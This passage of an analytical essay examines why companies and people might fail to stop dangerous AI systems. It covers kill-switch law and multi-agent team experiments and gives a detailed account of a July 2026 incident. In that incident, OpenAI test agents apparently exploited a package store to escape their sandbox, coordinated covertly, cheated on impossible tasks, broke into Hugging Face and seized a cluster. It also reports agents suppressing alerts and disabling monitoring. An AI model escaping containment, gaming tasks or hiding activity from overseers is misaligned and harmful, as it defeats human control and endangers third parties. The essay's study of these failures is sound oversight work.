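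Ng and Clifton's simulated witnesses also learn from experience. Those who meet with disapproval become less willing to act, and some stop acting permanently. A company that cut off a harmless agent and drew public criticism might also become less willing to act. Early signs that an AI system is dangerous, such as unusual network traffic, resemble the ambiguous situations more than they resemble a street fight or a payoff table. The high rates of intervention on the street may therefore overstate how readily companies would respond to such signs.

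### Diffusion of responsibility in teams of AI agents

AI agents increasingly monitor other software, including other agents. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents that look after safety when working alone still do so in a team. They gave the same task either to a single agent or to a team of nine, with one project manager and eight programmers. All nine ran on the same Claude model from Anthropic. The manager divided the work into eight parts, one for each programmer. In the basic team, the programmers could not message one another.

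In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and missing a case was fatal. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient at or below $1,000. It could not do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis and the budget allowed treatment for only 14. The safety score was the share of sepsis cases that the program caught.

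A second task was to build a program that recommended news articles, where favoring popular articles conflicted with avoiding misinformation. Its safety score was the share of recommended articles that were not misinformation. The table shows how far the teams' average score fell below that of single agents. There were about 30 runs of each arrangement for each model.

| Model | Sepsis task | News task |
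|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 points | 15 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 point | 14 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35 points | 12 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36 points | 17 points |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 59 points | 3 points |

Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on the other. A developer could not have predicted a team's behavior from a single agent's performance or from a team's performance on a different task.

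To find the cause, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the agents' records and note whether any agent had tested the finished program on real data, noticed that it was missing patients, and tried to fix it. The model had to quote evidence from the records for each behaviour it marked as present. Teams of Mythos Preview agents tested the whole program less often than single agents did, so they found fewer problems, and they were less likely to fix the ones they found. Some agents argued that the harm did not need fixing, left it to another agent or ignored it.

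Srinivasan and colleagues then checked how much of the gap these behaviours could explain. On the sepsis task, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams, averaged over the five models. Among runs with similar testing, noticing and fixing, the difference was only 4 points. About 84% of the gap was therefore associated with these three behaviours, a pattern the researchers interpret as diffusion of responsibility. They caution that this does not prove the behaviours caused the gap, because they assigned the team structures at random but only observed the behaviours. On the news task, the same behaviours accounted for only 16% of the gap, and that result was not statistically significant.

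Agents had no revenue or job to lose by checking the whole program, so the experiment was not a volunteer's dilemma. They mostly kept to the parts the manager had given them, which was a problem because no part included the safety of the whole program. Srinivasan and colleagues point out that keeping to an assigned part can be sensible, because an agent that goes beyond its instructions can also do harm.

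The researchers had programmers review one another's work in some teams, and had separate reviewers or the manager do so in others. None of these arrangements reliably closed the gap, even when the reviewers had instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. Telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for the system's safety didn't reliably work either. That instruction gave eight agents the same duty without establishing who should carry it out.

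The most reliable remedy combined a designated safety lead with a written safety specification. The lead, one of the eight programmers, had to make sure that the finished system met the safety goal, and it could change any file. A reviewer examined one part at a time and could only ask for changes. The manager wrote the specification before dividing up the work and shared it with everyone. The table gives the average improvement over the basic team.

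| Arrangement | Sepsis task | News task |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 points | 12.4 points |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 points | 4.3 points |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 points | 1.5 points |
| Team with a safety specification | 15.2 points | 5.3 points |
| Team with both a lead and a specification | 31.8 points | 8.5 points |

The lead and the specification seem to have worked in different ways. Testing, noticing and fixing accounted for 76% of the improvement from the lead but only 6% of the improvement from the specification. The specification did not make agents test more, and the researchers infer that it made them more cautious when writing their own parts. On the news task, the lead alone achieved almost nothing, but the two together closed about two thirds of the gap.

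The researchers also tried a similar remedy on teams writing consulting proposals, some for unethical clients. With Opus 4.1, an independent ethics lead raised the team's ethics score above that of a single agent, and adding a written specification raised it further.

A higher safety score does not always mean better judgment, because a program that treated every patient would catch every case of sepsis but would use four times the budget. The study tested only Claude models, and every team consisted of copies of one model. Agents from different developers might divide responsibility differently.

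Shehata and Li (2026), in *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, examined 22,500 interactions with models from three developers. They gave each model a problem and told it that up to five other AI models agreed on an answer, which was wrong. With two peers, the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 fell from 100% to 43% on one set of problems and from 98% to 9% on another. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro fell to 59% in one case, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 never adopted the peers' answer, regardless of their number.

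The models sometimes reasoned correctly but still gave the wrong answer. In one condition with two peers, 68% of the reasoning was valid but only 23% of the final answers were correct. In one case, swapping the order of the two peers raised accuracy from 37% to 61%.

Despite the study's title, this result is closer to conformity than to leaving a task to others, though Shehata and Li write that their design cannot separate the two. The peers were imaginary, and a model lost nothing by disagreeing with them. The result is more relevant to monitors that see one another's verdicts, because one mistaken report that a system is safe could lead others to withdraw a correct warning.

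Neither study tested whether agents would intervene against a rogue AI system. The teams in *Aligning AI Teams* had to correct faults in a program they were building, and Shehata and Li's models only had to answer a question. A direct test would let several agents cut off another agent that was doing harm, leave whichever agent did so worse off, and vary how many agents were able to intervene. It would also have to include harmless agents that looked suspicious, because otherwise an agent that cut off every other agent would get a perfect score.

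## Who can shut down or contain an AI system, and at what cost

In the example, any one of the three firms can stop the dangerous agent alone. In practice, the parties that can interrupt an AI system control different things, and some have much more to lose than others. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University white paper (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), arranges the options in the United States into six escalating steps, from monitoring to cutting grid power. The early steps fall mainly to the developer, which trained the model, and the deployer, which puts it to use.

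The table gives the white paper's steps and actors. The costs follow from what each action would interrupt.

| Step | Who can act | Main cost to that party | Who else might stop the system | Is one act enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Monitoring | Developer, deployer | Staff time and false alarms | Nobody, until someone notices | Only if the warning reaches someone who can act |
| 2. Revoking credentials or disconnecting voluntarily | Developer, cloud provider | One customer's business | Deployer | If the agent has no other access |
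| 3. Shutting down the model | Developer | Revenue from all the model's users | Whoever runs the servers | If no copies run elsewhere |
| 4. Closing the facility | Data center operator | Claims from every tenant | Deployer, if it knows | If the system runs at one site |
| 5. Cutting network links by order | Internet carriers, exchanges, data center operator | Outages for unrelated customers | Facility operator | Rarely, since every route must close |
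| 6. Cutting grid power | Utility, grid operator, government | Legal claims and wider disruption | Facility operator | Not if there is backup power |

### From monitoring to the power grid

The other steps depend on monitoring, though monitoring alone doesn't stop a system. If either the developer or the deployer could recognize the danger alone, each may leave the work to the other, which makes monitoring a volunteer's dilemma. Often, however, the developer sees the model's inputs and outputs, while the deployer sees what the agent does on the deployer's own network. If the danger is apparent only when their observations are combined, they are in a threshold game.

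Revoking credentials comes closest to the original example. The developer can suspend the account the agent uses to access the model, and the cloud provider can disconnect the agent's servers. If the agent needs both, either act is enough to stop it, and each firm would rather the other upset the customer. Goryachev points out in a post on kill switches that a deployer using someone else's model can also take its own agent offline, but has no control over the underlying model.

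The volunteer's dilemma changes if the agent has access that nobody knows about. Revoking one form of access would leave the others, so a firm could lose a customer without stopping the agent. Colgan and colleagues note that agents in testing have already acquired and used credentials, tokens and accounts unknown to their operators.

Only the developer can shut down the model itself, and this costs far more than suspending one account. Suppose that a model earns $10 million a day, including $20,000 from the customer running the agent, and that the developer would lose $10 million if nobody stopped the agent. Over three days, suspending the account would cost the developer $60,000, while shutting down the model would cost $30 million. The developer would suspend the account if nobody else could act, so that step can be a volunteer's dilemma. It would not shut down the model even if nobody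 else could act, because the shutdown would cost three times as much as the loss it prevented.

Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji tell policymakers in *AI Kill Switches* that an intervention at any level can be narrow or broad, such as disconnecting one chip or a whole data center, and that broader interventions risk more collateral damage. A precise switch therefore spares bystanders and can also bring c below b for a firm that would otherwise do nothing.

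The operator of a data center can switch off the building without the developer's help. In a colocation center, where many firms rent space for their machines, a shutdown would also cut off tenants who have nothing to do with the agent. The operator may lose little if the agent attacks hospitals in another state, apart from any damages a court later orders it to pay. Its b could then be well below its c, and it would have no reason to act even if everyone else had failed. Colgan and colleagues list an unwilling operator as one reason this kind of shutdown fails. A court order could overcome the refusal, but only after a delay.

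Cutting network links is a threshold game in which everyone must take part. Blocking every path may require many carriers and internet exchanges, the places where networks connect. If each of ten parties independently has a 95% chance of closing its path in time, all ten succeed only about 60% of the time. A carrier that acts alone gets complaints from its customers while the agent uses another route. The white paper assumes that the authorities would compel carriers to cut the links, but it describes the available legal powers as ill-suited, untested or both.

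Cutting grid power is the least precise and most costly step in the white paper's ranking. A utility acting alone may also fail to stop the system, since on-site backup power kept data centers running in two recent events that cut them off from the grid. Someone would still have to shut off the generators. A volunteer's dilemma could arise only if a utility and a government agency could each cut all the power, and each would rather do it than leave the system running.

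Location also limits the later steps. Running a model takes much less computing power than training it, so the sites that could host a dangerous system are smaller, more numerous and less visible than those that could have produced it. In *What even is an AI kill switch?*, RAND scientist Michael Vermeer told Hall that a local cutoff was probably trivial to build, since one could unplug a cable, but that stopping a system worldwide would be almost impossible. Colgan and colleagues accept that pulling the plug is unlikely to work against an agent that can move to other machines faster than people can detect it and order a shutdown.

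The main volunteer's dilemma is therefore between parties on different steps of the ladder, when a developer, a cloud provider and a data center operator can each stop the same agent. Costs usually rise along the ladder, so the obvious rule is that the firm with the lowest cost should act first. Following that order strictly causes delay. If a disaster would come after ten days on average, and each of the first five steps took a day and failed, the chance of disaster before anyone reached the sixth would be 39%.

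### Four reasons why the early steps fail

Colgan and colleagues explain why the authorities might have to consider cutting power. The developer may be unwilling or unable to act, its systems may be compromised, or people may not agree in time that control has been lost.

A developer may be unwilling to shut down its system because of commercial or legal concerns. This is a volunteer's dilemma only if the developer would act when it was certain that nobody else could. Vermeer thinks that companies' incentives are "just not aligned to use a kill switch", even where building one would be easy, because a shutdown would disrupt their operations and put them at a competitive disadvantage. If he is right, many developers that appear to be free riding would refuse even if nobody else could act.

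A developer that cannot act against a system is no longer a potential volunteer. The white paper illustrates this with a mid-sized firm that licenses an advanced model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it in a colocation center. The license governs what the firm may build and sell, but it gives the developer no control over the adapted agent or its hardware. The agent breaks into a few hundred organizations, including utilities and hospital systems, and extracts payments that it presents as consulting fees. It also creates new credentials for itself, so no complete list of its access exists. Other parties may still wait for the developer because they wrongly assume it can shut the agent down. Their waiting can look like free riding, but telling them who controls the machines would correct the mistake.

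In the same scenario, the agent gives the firm falsified logs, so the firm's own monitoring shows nothing wrong. Colgan and colleagues call this a compromised system, one whose credentials and monitoring work against its owner. The firm's problem is mainly bad information. If the false logs make the danger seem unlikely enough, the firm does nothing, even if it knows that nobody else can act.

If any one party may act on its own judgment, each may hope that another will be first to declare an emergency, so the declaration is itself a volunteer's dilemma. If several parties must first agree that there is an emergency, they are in a threshold game, where nothing happens until enough of them act. Suppose a developer, a cloud provider and a government agency each have a 70% chance of recognizing the danger within a day, independently of one another. There is a 97% chance that at least one will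 recognize it in that time, but only a 34% chance that all three will. Requiring agreement makes mistaken shutdowns less likely but late ones more likely.

The four failures can also have a common cause. A capable system could persuade, deceive or coerce the people who would order a shutdown, or take over the computers that would carry it out. If three potential actors each had an independent 10% chance of failing, all three would fail once in a thousand cases. But if a single deception disabled all three 10% of the time, together they would be no more reliable than one. Colgan and colleagues conclude that if the four failures occurred together, it would be because a hostile system was trying to cause them, not because of bad luck.

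### Preparing to recognize an emergency

Before the incidents of 2026, RAND examined the problem of recognizing a loss of control. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) defines loss of control as a situation in which human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. RAND found no clear threshold for triggering an emergency response and no consistent approach to escalation across companies' safety frameworks. Detection relied on developers' own monitoring and pre-release tests, with little checking by outsiders.

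The first recommendation is that governments and developers use the same definition and detection criteria. Developers should then write escalation procedures, practice them regularly and prepare fast, flexible containment measures. Governments should consider mandatory incident reporting and protect employees who disclose dangers.

A shared threshold would help with both forms of disagreement. It would raise p for every firm at the same time, and a firm that acted after the threshold was crossed would have less reason to fear looking foolish. But it would not settle which firm should act, so firms that all recognize the same emergency can still wait for one another.

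In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, proposes a graded scale of warnings. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use, level 4 covers widespread incidents with measurable harm, and level 5 means that control mechanisms are fundamentally compromised and corrective measures no longer work. A company that waited for certainty might not act until level 5, when it could already be unable to shut the system down. In a volunteer's dilemma, a useful trigger for action must therefore come while one volunteer's action is still enough.

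In April and June 2025, IST ran exercises simulating an urgent loss of control at an AI company. Its *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* reports that monitoring and response lagged well behind what models could do.

Automatic switches would reduce the need for a person to volunteer during the emergency. OpenAI rebuilt its response system after the July 2026 breach of the AI platform Hugging Face. It aims for "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). The company would still bear the cost of each shutdown, but it would decide in advance, before any competitor could act instead.

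Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, suggested a stronger version to Hall, in which each data center chip stops unless it receives a message from the authorities every minute. The system would shut down if the messages stopped, so nobody would have to act first. The danger would then be that false alarms or lost messages could stop harmless systems that people depend on.

### Who may order a shutdown

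As of late 2026, US officials have no quick and clearly lawful way to cut power to a data center if an AI system escapes control. Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug* (2026) explains that grid rules do not anticipate an urgent disconnection of an industrial facility, or software in one building that harms people thousands of miles away. Colgan and colleagues say that if private firms will not act, the realistic route is through the courts. The AI system might have copied itself elsewhere by the time a court ruled.

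The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, would allow faster action. After consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to suspend users, stop running a system or shut it down completely. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours and go to a federal appeals court within 60 days, but asking for reconsideration would not suspend the order.

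The Secretary would first have to determine that a covered incident had occurred. The bill's definition includes:

- interference by the system with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- unintended conduct that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage;
- concealment by the system of its abilities, intentions or actions from monitoring;
- pursuit of a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

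The bill excludes incidents within structured testing. It covers only systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to develop, and only companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year.

These limits exclude many of the parties on the ladder. In the white paper's example, the developer might be covered but has no control over the agent, while the mid-sized firm that runs it probably earns too little to be covered. A carrier, utility or data center operator would not be covered merely for serving the system. An order could therefore reach a company that cannot shut the system down but miss the one that can. Colgan and colleagues criticize current proposals more generally for concentrating on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how anyone would carry out the decision.

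Fines under the bill would reach $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for violating its emergency provisions. A company that earned $500 million a year from a system would take in about $1.4 million a day, so defying an order would cost it far more than obeying. Above $7.3 billion a year, daily revenue would exceed the highest daily fine. The Secretary could also ask the Attorney General to take the company to court.

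Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill on July 23, 2026. It was still in committee in late November, when Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported that Lieu wanted it passed before the current Congress ends. The separate FRONTIER Act deals with oversight of advanced AI, and its original text would stop states from adding requirements on audits, transparency and incident reports. Feldgoise and colleagues also link to a Senate proposal, another House bill and a September order in which California's governor sought to advance a kill switch.

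Hall reports that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark also floated mandatory kill switches in September 2026. Such a requirement would leave open how officials could order their use. A law could, for example, require the government to show a court that a system posed an imminent danger before blocking it. That would protect companies from mistaken or political orders better than the AI Kill Switch Act, which puts the order before any court review. It would also delay the shutdown at a time when, according to the white paper, an agent would probably be spreading.

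A commentator quoted in TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World’s Most Powerful* warns that officials can abuse a shutdown power that is too concentrated, and that one spread too widely is useless when it is needed. The second problem is close to the volunteer's dilemma. If five agencies could each order a shutdown, and the one that did so would be blamed for the disruption, they might wait for one another as companies do.

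The UK government rejected calls for a kill switch in September 2026. The objection in the headline of Hale (2026), *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, is that the most powerful systems would still come from the United States. A British switch would have no effect on servers abroad, but it could matter for copies running in British data centers, where no other government would have the authority to order a shutdown. Without one, Britain would have to rely on its existing laws or on companies acting voluntarily.

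### Would companies wait for the government?

A government that can order a shutdown gives companies another party to wait for. In the earlier example of firms that decide one after another, each firm does nothing if it knows that a later one will act. If a government can reliably shut a system down, every company that could act before it might also wait.

How long firms would wait depends on which of them the government is likely to order to shut the system down. If the government will pick one of several identical firms at random on a known date, the order works like the random draw in Morath's model. Suppose three firms each lose $1 million a day until one of them pays $12 million to shut the system down. All three wait if the order is less than 8 days away, and 8 days is also the average delay without a government.

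The firms wait for the government, but the agent still stops sooner than it would without a government order. If the order is further off, the mean delay is the same as with no order. In this model, then, a government power never lengthens the mean delay as long as the firms know when it will be used.

If one particular firm is certain to receive the order, it gains nothing by waiting, because it would pay the $12 million anyway after several more days of damage. It may still wait if obeying an order costs less than acting voluntarily, for instance because customers could not blame it for the interruption. If an order reduced its cost to $7 million, the firm would wait for any order it expected within five days. Giving a justified voluntary shutdown the same legal protection as an ordered one would remove that reason to wait. The AI Kill Switch Act contains no explicit immunity for ordered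 or voluntary shutdowns, although a company under orders could argue that it had no choice.

The bill also does not require a company to stop a dangerous system before it receives an order. The company would only have to maintain the means to stop the system and report a covered incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it. It could therefore keep the system running for two weeks, longer than the delays in the example, without telling the government.

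The evidence that companies would behave this way is indirect, because the bill is not law and no company has yet had to choose between acting and waiting for an order under it. In the experiment by Babcock and colleagues, most of the groups that found a volunteer did so only in the last moments before a deadline. That supports the prediction that people use the time they have, but the participants had no authority that could step in for them. Vermeer's view of companies' incentives also suggests that a company that fails to act under a new law might have failed to act without it.

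Waiting would do the most harm if companies overestimated the government's ability to act quickly. Firms that expect an order within three days will hold back, and if none has come by then, they may believe one is about to arrive. Meanwhile, officials could still be looking for the right data center or preparing a case for a judge. Public talk of a kill switch could create this expectation before any agency has a working one.

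## The July 2026 OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated part of its network and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. By then, agents at OpenAI had been behaving unexpectedly for two months, and some staff had noticed. No other case has such a detailed public record of who could have acted first and what they knew.

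The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can exploit flaws in software. Each ran in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with no direct access to the internet. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. The agents could install software only through an internal package store, and they escaped by exploiting flaws in it. Many had tasks that were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's August 26 technical report, none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these accounted for 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. The agents looked for ways to cheat instead of giving up. Most of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

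The table follows OpenAI's account, with dates in Coordinated Universal Time.

| Date | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| May 12 | Left the first known message for other agents in the package store | Nothing known |
| May 26 | Used the store to reach the internet | Around this time, an OpenAI team noticed messages and forbidden internet access |
| June 26–27 | Gained administrator control of the store | On-call staff investigated an alert and advised that the test could continue |
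| July 4–6 | Overloaded the store until it failed | OpenAI took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt it |
| July 7–8 | Regained internet access and started a new message board | OpenAI restarted its tests |
| July 10 | Found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in public data | Nothing known |
| July 11–13 | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face cut off their access |
| July 16–17 | Kept running inside OpenAI | Hugging Face disclosed the attack, and OpenAI asked whether its own data was affected |
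| July 19 | Gained administrator control of an OpenAI computing cluster | OpenAI investigated an alert and began stopping the tests |
| July 20–21 | Lost their remaining access | The companies connected their investigations, and OpenAI disclosed its role |

### Who noticed the early signs

There are three possible reasons why nobody stopped the agents sooner. Perhaps nobody knew what the agents were doing. Perhaps someone knew but thought stopping them was another person's job, which would be diffusion of responsibility. Or perhaps someone knew and held back in the hope that another person would act, as in a waiting game.

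The late-May observation rules out complete ignorance. But OpenAI has not named the team or said whether the team could stop the training run, whom it told or how serious it thought the problem was. Stopping the run would have lost some training time on a model that had no customers. The published record is consistent with several explanations. The team might have assumed that security staff would deal with the problem, or waited for someone else to take the blame for an interruption. It might also have found the behavior odd but harmless, or reported it to someone who did nothing.

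On June 27, a monitoring tool detected agents scanning the research network, and responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run. They saw that agents were using the package store to leave each other messages and to get into other parts of the network. OpenAI would have lost the test results and some computing time by stopping the run, but the on-call staff advised that stopping was not required.

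Someone was on duty that day, investigated and made a decision. Nothing published suggests that the staff privately thought the run was dangerous and left it for others to stop, so this was probably neither diffusion of responsibility nor a waiting game. They more likely underestimated the danger. If a break-in would have harmed OpenAI a hundred times as much as stopping the run, for example, stopping was worthwhile only if the chance of a break-in was above 1%.

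After the outage, responders found on July 5 that the agents had taken administrator control of the store. Within two days, the responders had removed the shared credential, blocked the known routes, and told the store's developer, JFrog, about the flaw. But the leaders of the response did not know about the message board or understand why communication among the agents mattered. The late-May team had seen messages on the board, and the responders on June 27 had worked out what it was for.

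Dividing information this way can prevent action even if nobody is free riding. Suppose the chance of a break-in initially seems to be 1 in 10,000, and three groups each hold a separate piece of evidence that raises the odds tenfold. Each group alone would put the chance at about 0.1%, below the 1% needed to justify a stop. Someone with all three pieces would put it at about 9% and stop the run.

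The clean-up may also have reassured people who had noticed the earlier signs, since they could reasonably think the security team had solved the problem. There is no public evidence of this, but agents were back on the internet within a day of the restart. OpenAI accepted in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that some early signals should have led it to respond sooner, and that weaknesses in how it escalated warnings contributed to the incident.

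### Two companies that acted separately

Hugging Face detected the intrusion with help from AI models that sort through security alerts. It closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, revoked credentials and informed law enforcement. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, said that the company still didn't know which model had driven the attack.

Hugging Face had no reason to wait, because its own data was at risk and it did not know of anyone else who could stop the agents. But its action mainly protected Hugging Face. The agents lost access to its systems on July 13 and then turned back to OpenAI's network, where they kept gaining access for another six days. The incident was therefore not a volunteer's dilemma between the companies, because only OpenAI could stop all the agents with a single act. A volunteer's dilemma could have arisen only inside OpenAI,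 among the teams and employees able to stop a run.

The evidence favors the explanation that nobody at OpenAI knew what was happening from July 8 to 13. The company had monitors that checked its models' written reasoning for signs of misbehavior, but it did not run them on these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

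At about 01:30 on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including the main coordinators of the attack. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, suggests in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that an unexpected external process killed them, but does not know why. OpenAI's list of events includes no shutdown that day. If an employee stopped the agents because of the attack, someone knew about it a week before the July 19 alert. A technical fault could also have stopped them.

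On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer worried about its data. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates this contact to July 16. Hugging Face had publicly described a swarm of AI agents working from short-lived sandboxes, and OpenAI had seen its own agents take over a server less than two weeks before. OpenAI maintains that it still had no sign of a connection on July 19.

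The alert that day came at 12:03, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets, including keys to other systems, and took control of the cluster. The published events suggest that the delay came from a slow investigation rather than from people waiting for one another to act. Once OpenAI identified the source, OpenAI itself had to bear the burden of stopping its tests.

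On July 20, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked two of them during its own incident response. Each company had acted without knowing what the other was doing, so neither had been waiting for the other to act.

The duplicated effort took almost no extra work and turned out to be useful. The matching credentials suggested that both companies were investigating the same attack, and Hugging Face added that an OpenAI server's address had appeared in its investigation. The date Hugging Face first noticed that address is not public. If Hugging Face already had it on July 17, a fuller exchange that day could have led OpenAI to its own agents before they took over the cluster.

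### How the agents treated one another

METR investigated the agents' behavior with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the main message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Any of these agents could have tried to alert a person. METR searched about 1,300 transcripts and found only three to six in which an agent considered doing so, and none went through with it.

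One of those agents reasoned that reporting was not its task, and others saw no way to reach a person. Some raised their concerns on the message board instead, where only other agents would read them. The agent that thought reporting was not its task sounds like a case of diffusion of responsibility, and it recalls the programmers in *Aligning AI Teams* who kept to their assigned parts. But most of the agents were taking part in the attack, so they were not bystanders. More than 99% apparently never considered alerting anyone. Researchers would have to give single agents the same chance to report an attack before they could tell whether the presence of others made a difference.

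The agents were much more willing to make sacrifices for one another. To learn how the test was scored, some ran experiments that could ruin their own task, although only the other agents could use the results. METR did not notice the obvious kind of free riding, in which an agent gets others to do the general work while it pursues its own task. Coordinating agents recruited volunteers that had little computing budget left, or that believed they had already spoiled their chances, so the volunteers had little to lose. An agent with a large budget hesitated but agreed after others pressed it. The agent that had first proposed one of these experiments removed its own version shortly before finishing, because it judged the risk to its task too high.

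AI agents can therefore volunteer to help their group even when they gain nothing from it, but here the volunteers were helping the group cheat. OpenAI thinks the unauthorized cooperation grew out of training in which agents had learned to work together. Training agents to help one another does not ensure that any of them will act against the group when it becomes dangerous.

A few agents did resist. OpenAI quotes some that left the message board because they considered the hacking unethical, and reports that some took destructive action to stop a transfer of private data. These are real cases of agents acting against other agents, which the experiments had not tested. OpenAI does not say how many agents resisted or whether they succeeded. METR found that ethical objections only rarely limited what agents did.

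The transcripts behind these findings were so long that METR had to leave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had also taken part in the attack. METR found that it made errors and adopted the point of view of the agents it was studying, and could not rule out deliberate deception.

### Who disclosed what, and when

Hugging Face disclosed the incident first, before it knew who was responsible. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its role on July 21, the day after discovering it. By then OpenAI had little to gain from silence, because Hugging Face had evidence that pointed to an OpenAI server. The quick disclosure is therefore little evidence of whether a company would expose its own system if nobody else had evidence against it. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly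 believed OpenAI had no malicious intent.

OpenAI disclosed more over the following weeks. On July 28, it said its models had used exposed credentials for four accounts on other services during the incident. At the Black Hat security conference on August 5, it described the message board and traced the agents' activity back to May. The July statement did not mention the late-May observation or the June 27 decision, but the technical report of August 26 included both. Until OpenAI revealed those signs, outsiders could not have asked why nobody had acted on them.

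METR did not examine what the late-May team knew or why the on-call staff let the test continue, because OpenAI limited the investigation to June 26 through July 13 and excluded OpenAI's response from it. METR took no payment, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report. METR also acknowledged a concern that harsh treatment might discourage other developers from inviting outside investigators. This concern influenced some of its editing decisions, but METR stands by its conclusions.

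In July, after OpenAI disclosed its role but before METR began its own investigation, METR called for independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants these researchers to be able to run the models involved and examine the training data. That would help explain how the agents came to misbehave. Investigators would also need to interview employees and read their messages to learn whether they left the problem to one another.

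### OpenAI's pause and its new rules

By July 23, OpenAI had shut down all work with the main model's family except for one little-used version, which it found and stopped on July 29. On July 25 it halted all training and use of the main model and models derived from it. It then paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn from rewards, on its latest models intended for release. Axios reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced the company to pause. On August 26, smaller training runs were under way, but the largest planned run was still on hold.

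The research model had no customers, so shutting it down disrupted OpenAI less than the pause, which the company says caused significant costs and delays. OpenAI paused only after the break-in, when it no longer doubted the danger. The pause is therefore weak evidence that a company would accept similar costs and delays after only a warning like the one on June 27. It also applied only to OpenAI's own models, while the employee petition that followed called for a slowdown across the industry.

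OpenAI is also centralizing its response to incidents. Its plan sets out which behavior staff must escalate, which teams must respond, and who may stop a run or approve its restart. For the most severe alerts, responders must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On June 27 the test continued because nobody saw enough reason to stop it. Under the new rule, staff who were unsure about such an alert would have to pause the activity, but they could still dismiss a real warning if they were confident it was false.

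The 30-minute rule applies jointly to the safety, security and research teams, so each could still leave the decision to the others. The plan to specify who may stop a run could prevent that if it names one person for each alert. OpenAI is also working on a system that would automatically end a test if the staff it alerts do not respond within a short time. Staff could still wait for the system to act, but only briefly.

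### Investigations and California's lawsuit

On August 4, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and counterparts in other states sent OpenAI a letter about the break-in. Alabama opened an investigation later that month. Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI did not notice the attack until well after Hugging Face had contained it and the FBI had been alerted.

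On November 16, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. He alleges that the company misled the public about safety and knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards. He wants the court to declare OpenAI's conduct a public nuisance, order changes and make the company give up any profits from risky practices (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He describes the attack as "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*).

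The complaint also alleges that OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state claims OpenAI answered subpoenas largely with public information and blog posts. OpenAI replied that it had cooperated constructively, and that the suit seemed to single it out for a problem every major AI lab had identified.

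If California wins, b will rise, because AI companies will have more to lose by letting a dangerous test continue. But the suit may also convince other companies that it is safer to publish less, because Bonta's case rests partly on OpenAI's own publications, including an October report that agents inside the company had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring.

If the case reaches the exchange of evidence, California could seek the messages that OpenAI staff sent each other in late May and on June 27. These might show whether anyone wanted to stop the agents but expected someone else to do it, which the published reports leave out.

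## Exposing a dangerous system from inside a company

An employee who cannot shut down a dangerous AI system may still be able to expose it by telling executives, a regulator or the public what the company is concealing. If one credible disclosure is enough to make others intervene, all the employees who know the same fact face a volunteer's dilemma.

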